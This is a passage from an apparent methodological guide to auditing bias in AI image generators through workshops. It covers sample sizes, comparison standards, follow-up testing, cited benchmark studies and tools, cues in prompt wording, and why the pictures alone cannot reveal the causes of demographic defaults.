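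The 71% for OpenAI's model is also an uncertain guide to its results with other prompts. If we treat the 1,600 pictures as independent, the interval is only 68% to 73%, but this covers only the average for these four prompts. If we instead treat the prompts as a small sample of all the ways to ask for an unspecified person, a rough interval runs from about 19% to 100%. With 400 pictures per prompt, we can estimate the result for a wording such as "someone" very precisely, but we learn very little about other wordings. A workshop has the opposite strength because it tests many wordings, with few pictures of each.

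### Choosing a standard

The size of the diversity gap depends on which standard the count is compared with. Suppose 45 out of 50 pictures of "a bus driver" show men. The comparison figures in this table are invented.

| Standard | Expected share of men | Gap | Range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | 29 to 46 points |
| National workforce | 88% | 2 points | 9 points too few men to 8 points too many |
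| Drivers in the participants' town | 70% | 20 points | 9 to 26 points |

The same 50 pictures can show a very large gap, a moderate one, or no detectable gap, depending on which of the three standards they are compared with. The organisers should therefore choose the standard before they see the count, or report all three results. A workforce figure is a reasonable choice for a picture that claims to document a profession today. Equal shares make more sense for a careers poster, which shouldn't suggest to girls that bus driving is a job for men. The prompt "a person" has no workforce figure, and using a population figure means choosing which population to count.

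Some researchers build the standard into their method. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) defines an unbiased model as one that gives every alternative equally often, but leaves the user to decide whether a difference matters. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to list plausible variations of a prompt, then checks whether the pictures cover them. This method can test features for which no census exists, such as the setting of a picture, but the researchers acknowledge that the language model may have gaps of its own.

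Participants' expectations often differ from any official figure. In interviews for *I don't see myself represented here at all*, a man from an Indian city accepted that most pictures of "a person from India" would look rural, because most of the country is. He still expected one or two in 50 to look like him, but none did. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh was disappointed that none of 50 pictures showed anyone like her, and said, "We're small but we're there".

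It is reasonable to want every group to appear in a set of 50 pictures, but proportional representation doesn't guarantee it. If a group makes up 1% of a population, a generator that matched the population perfectly would still leave the group out of about 60% of sets of 50. It would take about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member. So an absence from 50 pictures doesn't show that a small group is under-represented compared with the census. A participant can still argue that a generator should show small groups more often than their census share, and the report can record that as a view about what the standard should be.

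### Why a collection of failures gives no rate

A collection that keeps only failures, as PLACES did, shows what can go wrong but not how often, because 30 bad pictures could come from 40 requests or from 4,000. For the same reason, a workshop can't calculate a rate from the pictures that participants chose to put on the wall.

A count out of all the images generated can still mislead if the prompts were selected for giving bad results. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai and colleagues measured the effect of their selection. Each of their 4,705 scenes had a neutral prompt, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", and two versions that named a group, one matching a recorded stereotype and one contradicting it. The image model Qwen-Image made three pictures for each prompt. The researchers kept the 1,831 scenes in which at least one of two AI judges found the pictures from the neutral prompt closer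 to the stereotype than to its opposite.

They then made new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones. This time, 61.2% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. The selection clearly found real defaults, but almost four in ten of the apparent defaults did not reappear. The retest also used three pictures per prompt, so chance probably affected both rounds. A workshop that picks its most striking sets of four pictures should expect some of its apparent defaults to disappear in a retest too.

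Weighting the results for the kept and rejected scenes by the number in each group suggests that about 29% of the original 4,705 would lean towards the stereotype on new pictures. The study's best-known figure, that Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of neutral pictures and its opposite in 5%, covers only scenes that the researchers had kept because they leaned. Even the 29% applies only to scenes based on stereotypes that somebody had already written down, and ordinary prompts could give a much lower figure.

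### The follow-up test

The organisers can run this test in the week after the workshop:

1. Choose the prompts by a written rule. For example, take the ten prompts for which the most people independently noted the same default, and add ten drawn at random from the rest of the log.
2. Freeze the wording, including any spelling mistakes, along with the language, the settings and the product version.
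3. Write down the feature to count, the standard, and the result that would confirm a default, such as an interval that lies entirely above 70%.
4. Generate at least 50 pictures per prompt, each from a separate request in a new chat, and record every refusal.
5. Code the pictures with the workshop's codebook, and leave out the original four.
6. Do the same with a paired prompt.
7. Repeat both prompts on a second generator.
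8. Report the result for every prompt, including those whose default disappeared.

The random prompts in step 1 serve the same purpose as the rejected scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. If seven of the ten chosen prompts and six of the ten random ones have a default, defaults are common across the group's prompts. If none of the random ones do, the participants found unusual cases. The original four pictures don't belong in the count because the organisers chose the prompt based on them, so including them would bias the result towards the apparent default.

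Comparing paired prompts takes more pictures than estimating one share, because chance affects both counts. If 45 of 50 pictures of "a doctor" show men, compared with 30 of 50 for "a doctor in Lagos", the difference is 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 45 points. This is enough to conclude that naming the city makes a difference, but not to estimate its size precisely. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10 points, would take several hundred pictures for each prompt.

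Defaults can differ between generators, so a different result on a second generator doesn't refute the first result. Balestrio's two image models had opposite gender defaults, so a workshop that used only one would have found a real default in that model but been wrong to generalize it to all AI image generators. If both generators show the same default, it is less likely to come from one company's prompt rewriting or filters, though it might still come from assumptions common to both models' training data.

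The report should include the apparent defaults that didn't replicate as well as the ones that did. If 27 of 50 new pictures show a man, the original four men were probably luck, and the organisers should tell the participants so. If the organisers leave such cases out, readers can't judge how reliable the participants' first impressions were. Testing two paired prompts on two generators, with 50 pictures for each combination, takes 200 pictures, which would cost about $2 to $42 at OpenAI's prices for GPT Image 2.

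### Counting at a larger scale

A careful follow-up covers perhaps 20 prompts. Larger studies can measure defaults across many scenes or very precisely for a few, and some of their findings would be almost impossible to make in a workshop. Balestrio found that OpenAI's model drew a woman fewer than once in a hundred tries when given the prompt "a human being". Showing this required repeating the prompt on the scale of 400 times, which a group of 20 people wouldn't do in a workshop. Balestrio also found that the software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, and nobody in 1,600 pictures from Google's model as Black or Asian. The average apparent age was 27 for Google's model and 32 for OpenAI's.

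These counts depend on the software, which recognised only two genders and a handful of racial categories. Google's model produced somewhat darker measured skin colours than OpenAI's, and women had darker measured skin than men. But Balestrio suggests that make-up may partly explain the gender difference, since warm tones and blush, which a workshop participant would see at once, change the measured colour of a cheek.

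Both companies have released newer image models since January. The closest thing to an update is part of *IMPLICIT-Bench*, published in September 2026, which ran the neutral prompts on OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly a picture shows the stereotype, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Nano Banana 2 3.2, while two open-weight models scored 3.2 and 3.4. The newer commercial models therefore still follow stereotypes in these selected scenes, about as much as the open-weight ones do. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly on race, religion and professions, so its average leaves out many of the most sensitive scenes. These scores can't be converted into shares of men and women, and neither study tested OpenAI's Images 2.5 or 2.6.

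The most useful result for workshops is Dai and colleagues' finding that Qwen-Image followed requests less reliably when they contradicted its default. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. In 31% of pictures for the opposite request, it drew the stereotype anyway. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. A participant who struggles to correct a picture may have run into the same problem, which occurred across hundreds of scenes in the benchmark.

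The 52% figure for neutral pictures comes from one AI judge. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave 37% because it more often answered that a picture showed neither alternative. The two judges almost never gave opposite answers, so the direction of the defaults is much more certain than their size.

Automated judging also fails on some of the subjects workshop participants know best. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and social class, the judges usually couldn't identify which alternative a neutral picture showed. Even when the prompts named the attribute, both versions of a scene succeeded in at most 12% of cases. Dai and colleagues warn that a low score for these subjects is not evidence that a model avoids stereotypes. The recorded stereotypes are also in English and mostly American.

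### Asking people about 50 pictures at a time

*I don't see myself represented here at all* combined larger sets of pictures with human judgement. The researchers chose the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 pictures for each. In 133 online sessions in late 2023, people saw the 50 pictures for "a front-facing photo of a person", picked 20, and arranged them in a diamond from most to least like what they had expected. In interviews, another 14 people, all Stable Diffusion users, did the same with two prompts that matched their own nationality or gender.

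The researchers also measured how typical each picture was by calculating its similarity to the other 49. The picture that participants most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th out of 50 for typicality, while the third most typical picture usually ended up near the bottom of the diamond. So the model's most typical pictures did not match what participants had in mind when they thought of "a person". Participants also disagreed with one another. Even the favourite reached the top two rows in only 19 of the 133 sessions, so "what participants expect" should not be treated as a single standard.

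Participants raised ideas in the interviews that nobody had planned to measure. A non-binary participant from Britain called the pictures of non-binary people "women-lite". The researchers then compared those pictures with their sets for "man" and "woman" and found them much more similar to the set for "woman". A workshop and its follow-up should aim for the same order of work, with participants suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by calculation.

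Another check was less convincing. A Venezuelan participant said of the women in one set, "They all have the same nose!", and the researchers took high similarity scores as confirmation. But the scores for that set ran from 0.62 to 0.79, slightly lower than the 0.67 to 0.83 for "a person", so by this measure the pictures of Venezuelan women were no more alike than the pictures of people in general. The participant may still have been right about the noses, since the score compares whole pictures. Classifying the noses, or running the same calculation on 50 real portraits, would have been a better test.

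That participant's set for "a woman from Venezuela" also included eight black squares, which Stable Diffusion shows when its filter flags a picture as too sexual. A count would show only that eight of the 50 pictures were missing, but in the interview the participant was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes after learning what the squares meant. Participants in this study had little influence over what it tested compared with people in a workshop, because they chose between prompts that the researchers had written. They could react to Stable Diffusion's pictures of Venezuelan women but couldn't request other subjects, such as a Venezuelan wedding.

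### Letting software search for prompts

Two recent methods search for revealing prompts automatically. In Plitsis and colleagues' method, a language model extends a prompt a little at a time without mentioning gender. At each step, small classifiers use the image model's internal activity to estimate whether the picture is likely to show a man or a woman. The search keeps the continuations that most strongly favour the chosen gender while still reading like natural English. The researchers then check each finished prompt by generating ten new pictures from it.

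The search shows that a few harmless words can greatly change the proportion of men and women in the images. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "artist" produced 58% men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. The method also found prompts that gave strongly skewed results in two versions of the model that other researchers had corrected for bias, because the corrections worked best on the kinds of prompt their developers had tested. A workshop participant might well write "focusing intently", but would be unlikely to discover that those two words affected the results more than the job did.

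Some of the prompts are ones no person would type, such as one about a scientist "rugbyging over a complex laboratory equation". The method also needs access to the image model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini. Because it searches for the most extreme prompts, its percentages don't describe typical ones.

The method by Cohen and colleagues needs only the finished pictures. A language model proposes 15 short prompts, and the image model draws 15 pictures for each. The program then ranks the prompts by how poorly their pictures cover the plausible variations. It keeps the five worst, makes two altered versions of each, adds five new random prompts, and starts again. A run of 25 rounds requires more than 5,600 pictures, which are cheap to generate on a local model but could cost hundreds of dollars through a commercial service at higher quality.

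This search also found defaults that have nothing to do with people. One model always drew a playing dog on grass, and another always showed violets in close-up. For pictures of professions, the ranking by Cohen and colleagues' score agreed fairly well with how one-sided each profession is in US labour statistics (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a user study, people also tended to find the pictures from the discovered prompts more biased than those from random prompts. But the program can't detect which defaults might hurt somebody, so a dog on grass and an all-male set of scientists can get similar scores.

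The studies differ most in who chose the prompts and how many pictures they made of each:

| | Who or what chose the prompts | Pictures per prompt | What a workshop adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestrio | One researcher | 400 | Scenes that people would really ask for |
| Dai and colleagues | A language model, from recorded stereotypes | 3 | Subjects outside American stereotype lists |
| *I don't see myself represented here at all* | Researchers | 50 | Participants' own wording |
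| Plitsis and colleagues | A search for extreme gender or race shares | 10 | Ordinary prompts, and judgements beyond fixed categories |
| Cohen and colleagues | A search for low variety | 15 | A sense of which kinds of sameness matter |

### Software that helps people look

Vipera and ViBEx let a person explore hundreds of pictures without counting them by hand. Both run in a web browser and look suitable for a workshop, but their tests give little evidence about beginners.

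In Vipera, the user enters a prompt and chooses how many pictures to make. An AI model then draws a tree of what the pictures contain, with branches such as "doctor" and "office". If the user adds "gender" to the doctor branch, the AI labels the doctor's gender in every picture and shows the totals as a bar chart. It can also suggest further questions and new prompts, such as changing "doctor" to "nurse", and it shows the results for both prompts side by side.

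Huang and colleagues tested it with 20 students and four expert auditors, all with some experience of testing AI. Each person used three versions for 15 minutes each, starting with a simple one and ending with the full tool. With the full version, they asked more questions about the pictures, tried more prompts, and felt they had done better. But they bookmarked fewer charts or pictures as evidence, about 0.8 per prompt compared with 1.2 in the simple version. Because the full version always came last, some of these differences may come from practice, tiredness, or having already made the obvious discoveries.

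Beginners who use Vipera may trust the AI's mistakes and rely too much on its suggestions. Many participants noticed that the AI had labelled pictures wrongly, but only about half tried to correct the labels, and many trusted wrong results. The AI also wrote 78% of the questions and 51% of the prompts in the full version. One expert said that, without having used the simple version first, "I would probably just rely on AI guidance". Workshop organizers who want to learn what participants know would then be collecting the AI's ideas instead.

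ViBEx, the tool by Eschner and colleagues, starts with two sets of 50 pictures, such as one of women and one of men. The user types a description, such as "bright colours", and within a second or two the tool shows which set fits it better. It is this fast because it uses CLIP, an AI model that scores how well a picture matches a text. These scores can be misleading. When a user tested "black person" on sets that included nobody with dark skin, the best match was a dark silhouette.

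Three experts used ViBEx to list 20 possible gender differences in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers then generated 50 new pictures for each and had separate software classify the faces. The results confirmed that "beautiful" and "dark skin" lean towards women and "happy" towards men, but most of the other descriptions that had seemed to lean towards women produced mainly men.

Many of these failures probably occurred because the follow-up tested a different question from the one the experts had asked. They had mostly asked whether pictures of women show bare shoulders more often than pictures of men do, but the new pictures tested whether "a person with bare shoulders" is usually a woman. The first can be true and the second false if the model draws men whenever a prompt doesn't specify gender. The experts had tested four differences by generating new pictures from the description itself,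 and all four held up, although they had used only five pictures each. Organisers should check that the follow-up tests the same question the participant asked.

The ViBEx study also gave some support for having people look for biases. An automated system that used an older language model to suggest possible biases covered only half of the experts' ideas, and missed "happy" and "bright colours". However, the experts worked in AI, media ethics and related fields. The nine people in an earlier trial all had a background in computer science, yet two of them wrote most of the badly worded descriptions, such as "picture of a formal wear person". Small tests suggested that such wording can still give usable results. The experts thought that ViBEx would suit journalists and decision-makers, but the study didn't include any.

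For now, both tools are more useful to the person who analyses a workshop than to its participants. The analyst can load the participants' prompts, generate larger sets of images, and compare the AI's labels with hand coding on about 50 of them. The analyst can then use the charts to decide what to count properly. Participants who want to try the tools can do so at the end of the session, once the log contains their own prompts and observations.

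## Separating the participants' assumptions from the generator's

A picture shows both what the writer asked for and what the generator added, so a simple count of pictures mixes the two. Suppose a workshop has collected 60 prompts that each describe one person, with four pictures per prompt. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Men appear in 142 of the 240 pictures, or 59%, which looks like a slight lean towards men. Sorting the prompts by whether they state the person's gender gives a different result:

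| Prompts | Number | Pictures | Pictures showing men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender open | 35 | 140 | 112 (80%) |
| Gender stated | 25 | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 60 | 240 | 142 (59%) |

The pictures from the open prompts show a strong default that isn't visible in the pooled 59%. The 30% from the prompts that specified a gender mostly reflects the writers' choices, since they asked for a man in seven prompts and a woman in 18. The generator drew all 28 men they asked for, but it drew men in two of the 72 pictures that should have shown women. Those two errors are worth reporting separately as failures to follow the prompt.

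The pooled figure can even make a generator that favours men seem to favour women. Another group might state gender in 45 of its 60 prompts. If men still appeared in 80% of the pictures from prompts that didn't state gender and 30% of the pictures from prompts that did, they would appear in about 43% of that group's pictures overall.

The 80% also depends partly on the group, because people don't mention gender at random. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that in Stable Diffusion's training data, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Workshop participants may do the same, writing "a woman mechanic" when they imagine a woman but only "a mechanic" when they imagine a man. The open prompts would then contain a disproportionate number of scenes in which the writer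 and the generator make the same assumption. The organisers should therefore report the 80% as the share of pictures showing men for the prompts this group left open, not for pictures of people in general.

Prompts that don't mention people can have social defaults too, though the example leaves them out. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) took cars, laptops and other everyday objects and compared images from plain prompts with images from prompts that named a group of people. Across five image models, the images from plain prompts looked most like those for middle-aged and white people and least like those for women and the elderly, though the differences were modest.

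### Cues in the wording

Many words make one gender or ethnicity more likely without stating it. The attribute is still open, but the coders should note the cue beside it, because the cue may have influenced the picture.

Small changes to the setting in a prompt can change the gender of the people in the images. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. Plitsis and colleagues found gender associations for phrases such as "focusing intently" and for single words. "Computer" and "saxophone" went with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women. These results come mainly from old versions of Stable Diffusion, so these particular words may not matter in a current generator. But a participant who writes about a cosy library may still influence the person's gender without meaning to.

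Longer prompts contain more cues. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) had ChatGPT write 80 short scenes about pastors, judges, poets and rappers, with no names or demographic details. Half were neutral in tone and half slightly negative. ChatGPT then turned each scene into a prompt for DALL-E 3.

| Main figure | Pictures | Men | White people |
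|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Judge | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Poet | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Rapper | 20 | 20 | 13 |

Ferreira had expected the extra detail to bring out differences between situations, but the pictures were more uniform than those in an earlier study with short prompts. Women often appeared in the background, including in 17 of the 20 pictures of pastors, so counting everybody would have suggested much more variety than counting only the main figure. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival", in what looked like a group from the Indian subcontinent. Ferreira attributes this pattern to the system treating white men as the norm and showing other people mainly in situations it associates with them.

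One poet is very little evidence for that explanation, and Ferreira calls the study exploratory. The earlier study used a different image model, DALL-E Mini, so the comparison can't show that longer prompts caused the uniformity. ChatGPT had also rewritten the scenes before DALL-E 3 drew them. A workshop could test the idea more directly by generating 50 pictures each for "a poet performing at a cultural festival" and "a poet performing at a literary festival".

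Names are hard to code reliably. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested what four language models inferred from job applications. Given only a name and a title such as "Ms", the models identified gender in 99.9% of answers, though the title probably explains much of that result. They recognised Arab names in 93.5% of answers but Black names in only 45.8%. Looking names up in a published list doesn't solve the problem, because lists can differ. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used three lists of first names associated with Black and white men and women, and no name appeared in all three for any group. Both studies concern language models, and an image model may respond differently. If a prompt mentions "Amina", the organisers can ask the writer who Amina is, then replace the name with "a person" and see what changes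 in the images.

When a prompt uses dialect, the generator may just not recognize the word. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) changed one word in a standard American English prompt to its equivalent in another variety of English, and dialect speakers confirmed that the two versions meant the same. Given "A man driving his whip", where "whip" means a car in African American English, one early model failed to draw a car. People also rated how well pictures from OpenAI's 2025 image model matched the intended scene. Using the dialect word lowered their ratings by about 22% for short prompts and 9% for longer ones, which give more context. An automatic score for the short prompts fell by about 26% for African American, Chicano and Indian English, but only 5% for British English.

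If a Singaporean participant asks for an "ang pow" and gets something else, the organisers can try "red packet", which means the same thing. If that works, the generator can draw the object, but not from the local word. This is a failure, since the participant has to translate to get the right picture, but it isn't evidence of a default.

The expectations that participants wrote down before seeing any pictures can reveal cues the coders missed. Suppose the writers of the 35 open prompts had imagined a man in 24 cases and a woman in seven, and hadn't thought about gender in four. The same total of 112 men could arise in two very different ways:

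| What the writer imagined | Pictures | Men, result A | Men, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 96 | 78 (81%) | 91 (95%) |
| A woman | 28 | 22 (79%) | 8 (29%) |
| Didn't think about it | 16 | 12 (75%) | 13 (81%) |
| Total | 140 | 112 (80%) | 112 (80%) |

In result A, the generator drew men about equally often whatever the writer had imagined, so the wording probably didn't reveal the writers' assumptions. In result B, the pictures tended to match what the writers had imagined, even though no prompt stated a gender. If every prompt started in a new chat with memory switched off, the generator had only the prompt's wording to work from, so some of the words probably acted as cues. Perhaps the writers who imagined women had written about nurses. There are only seven such prompts, so the organisers can reread them to check.

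### What users ask for

Users can also ask for a stereotype directly. In *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, Asadchy and Schich analysed 1.8 million prompts that 10,380 people had sent to Stable Diffusion through the chat platform Discord. They selected the prompts that mentioned only one gender, using words such as "man" or "girl". About 68% of these described women, and the prompts about women were typically longer than those about men. The words that best distinguished prompts about women included "beautiful", "sexy" and "princess", while those for men included "masculine", "bearded" and "god".

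Users of Stable Diffusion had requested glamorous women and rugged men, but someone who saw only the pictures might blame the generator for them. The generator may also add glamour that nobody requested, as it did for the artist in de Groote and Riccio's study who asked for "a female AI research expert". A workshop can separate the two by coding adjectives such as "beautiful" as stated by the participant, and looking for added glamour only in pictures from prompts without such adjectives.

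Asadchy and Schich found that "engineer" was among the words more typical of prompts about women. Their analysis covered only prompts that mentioned a gender, and someone who imagines a man may just write "an engineer", so the finding probably doesn't mean that users mostly wanted female engineers. Because the analysis excluded prompts that didn't mention a gender, it also can't show what people assume when they leave gender open.

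The Discord users were early adopters, probably young and comfortable with technology, and the data does not include their gender. Discord makes it easy to see and reuse other people's prompts, so some of the wording may reflect that community's habits. Pensioners or nurses might describe people quite differently, which is a reason to record how each workshop's participants write.

### Three checks

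Exchanging prompts between groups shows how much a judgement depends on who makes it. Each group receives the other's prompts without the writers' names and fills in the checklist of expectations before seeing any pictures. For "a family having dinner", the writers might have imagined three generations on the floor around a shared dish, while the readers imagine two parents and two children at a table. Both groups then judge the same saved pictures for the same prompt, so any disagreement comes from the people. If the readers generated new pictures instead, chance or their account settings could also explain a difference.

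Removing one cue at a time shows which words affect the picture. These invented results are for 50 pictures per prompt:

| Prompt | Men |
|---|---|
| "a mechanic in overalls at work" | 48 |
| "a mechanic at work" | 47 |
| "a person in overalls at work" | 46 |
| "a person at work" | 29 |

Either the overalls or the job is enough to produce mostly men, so removing only one makes almost no difference. When both are removed, the number of men falls to 29 out of 50. This is close to an even split, so these results show a strong default for mechanics and for people in overalls, but not for people at work. Because removing one cue at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters, the organisers should also try a version with no cues and add them back one by one.

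Having a second group write on the same theme shows whether the result depends on the scenes the first group chose. The new participants need the same instructions and examples, because these influence what people write. If men again appear in about 80% of the pictures from open prompts, but in different scenes, the generator's default probably isn't limited to the first group's interests. If the share falls to 50%, the organisers can compare the subjects and cues in the two sets of prompts, and may find that the first group wrote mostly about building sites and the second about schools. The second group's prompts also help show whether the first group's habits were usual, such as stating gender in 25 of 60 prompts.

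### The participant as judge

Participants' assumptions affect both what they write and how they judge the pictures. Barve and colleagues tested 100 short prompts about nationalities, jobs and personal qualities on three generators. GPT-4o scored the pictures for stereotypes, using a list of questions about features such as clothing, age and background. It then rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the new pictures' average scores were 51% to 69% lower, depending on the type of prompt.

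The interviewees' preferences were much less decisive. In 153 comparisons, the 17 interviewees preferred the pictures from the rewritten prompts 72 times and those from the original prompts 66 times, with no clear preference in the other 15. Some found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had expected.

Preferring the original doesn't prove that someone likes stereotypes, because the rewriting changed other things too. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a portrait of someone confident and smartly dressed in a city, and many of the rewritten prompts produced groups instead of one person. For "a photo of a felon", the new pictures scored better but no longer seemed to match the request. Participants may have objected to the loss of detail or accuracy.

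Participants also judged groups they knew little about. One East Asian participant was unsure what Bangladeshi people look like and relied on memories of Indian friends. If someone in that position says a picture looks right, we learn more about their expectations than about Bangladesh. Barve and colleagues did not try to separate participants' existing biases from those of the generators.

Expectations about disability caused a similar problem for Mack and colleagues. In their experiment, 103 people rated pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities, and many wanted the subjects to "look" disabled. One participant said that a wheelchair "was all I needed to make my decision". Another objected to a picture of someone with epilepsy because he looked strong and confident, as if nothing were wrong with him. The lowest-rated of the pictures the researchers considered free of stereotypes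 showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough.

The task may have encouraged this, since a presentation about disability gives people a reason to want it visible. Before receiving any guidance, participants rated pictures without stereotypes higher on average than stereotyped ones for how well they represented the person (4.6 versus 3.9 out of 7). Some participants wanted scenes from everyday life, while others thought a realistic picture had to show suffering or a need for help.

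In the interviews, a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful picture and kept revising her prompt until the picture showed the anger and stress she knew from her own life. The AI feedback then warned that the new picture invited pity, and she disagreed. Unless judges also give their reasons, a label of "stereotyped" or "not stereotyped" doesn't distinguish her judgement from that of someone who assumes disabled people must look unhappy.

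### Assumptions that everyone in the room shares

People rarely complain about a default they share, so adding participants doesn't help if they all expect a doctor to be a man. The organisers therefore can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the generator has no default. They need to count the open attributes in all the pictures, including those nobody mentioned.

Participants can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who imagines a man and gets a woman may report an error even though the prompt left gender open. The written expectations let the organisers see whether the complaint is about something the prompt specified or something the writer took for granted.

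A mixed group may include someone who doesn't share the others' assumption. In Mack and colleagues' experiment, the 35 participants with disabilities tended to give stereotyped pictures lower ratings than the 65 without, although the sample was too small for a statistical comparison. Mixing people isn't enough if one person has to contradict everyone else, which is another reason to collect private notes before the discussion.

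A second group that meets separately avoids that pressure. It can look at the first group's saved pictures without seeing their comments, and write down anything that seems odd or missing. This works best when the second group differs from the first in a way that matters for the subject. For example, nurses might notice details in pictures of clinics that patients miss. If the second group raises nothing new, the two groups may still share an assumption, especially if they live in the same city and speak the same language.

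### What the pictures can't reveal about causes

Even if the 80% default survives all these checks, the pictures don't show why the generator draws men, because several causes could produce the same result. One possible cause is tuning, the further training developers give a model after its main training, often using people's ratings of its pictures.

| Possible cause | How it could produce mostly male doctors | What a test would need |
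|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Most of the doctors in them are men | The full training set, to count them |
| Captions | They say "woman doctor" for women but just "doctor" for men | The captions, to compare those that mention gender with those that don't |
| Tuning | The people who rated trial pictures preferred male doctors | The model from before and after tuning, to run the same prompts on both |
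| Product rules | A hidden instruction or automatic rewrite adds a man | A way to switch the rule off and repeat the prompt |

Access to training captions can change the conclusion. Seshadri and colleagues could examine Stable Diffusion's captions because its training data was public. For 62 occupations, they measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures. The difference averaged 12.6 percentage points, which suggested that the model greatly exaggerated the imbalance in its data. But many captions mentioned gender, and the test prompts didn't. When the researchers counted only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and left gender out, the difference fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7 points.

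The gap between training and generated pictures of engineers, which Smith and colleagues cite, has the same explanation. Among training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, only about 10% of the engineers were women, about the same share as in pictures generated from prompts that didn't mention gender either. Even with access to the image generator's training data, Seshadri and colleagues couldn't measure the contribution of the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, because the encoder's own training data was secret.

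Hidden instructions can influence an image before the generator starts drawing it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image models that use a language model to interpret prompts with four that don't. Those with a language model followed prompts better but showed stronger demographic defaults. That comparison alone doesn't identify the cause, because the models also differ in other ways. The researchers therefore removed the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the language model how to interpret requests. For neutral prompts about jobs, this weakened the association with gender in the numbers that guide the image.

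This is better evidence because everything else in the model stayed the same. Removing the system prompt made little difference to the overall variety of Qwen-Image's pictures, so the system prompt can't be the only reason they look alike. The researchers could do this test only because they could run the models themselves and change their instructions, which users of a closed product usually can't do. Ferreira suspected that human feedback during tuning had helped to make DALL-E 3's people so uniform, but could not check because OpenAI does not disclose the details of that tuning.

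Even with full access to the training data, researchers might find only a correlation. The most direct test of cause would be to change one of the correlated factors, such as the captions, then retrain the model and compare the results. For a large commercial model, only the developer is likely to have both the data and the money to do this.

Users can be harmed by a product without knowing which part of it is at fault, so a developer can't rebut a workshop's findings just by pointing out that nobody has identified the cause. The artist in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* who prompted for "intimacy" and never got a same-sex couple was left out, whether the cause was the training data or a filter. To support a claim like this, a workshop needs to show that the prompt was ordinary, that it didn't specify the attribute in question, and that the result recurs. It also needs the affected people's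 own account of the harm.

The cause still matters because a developer can change a hidden instruction quickly, while correcting the training data may mean training a new model. The workshop's organizers can give the developer the exact prompts, settings and pictures, and ask it to run the tests that outsiders can't.
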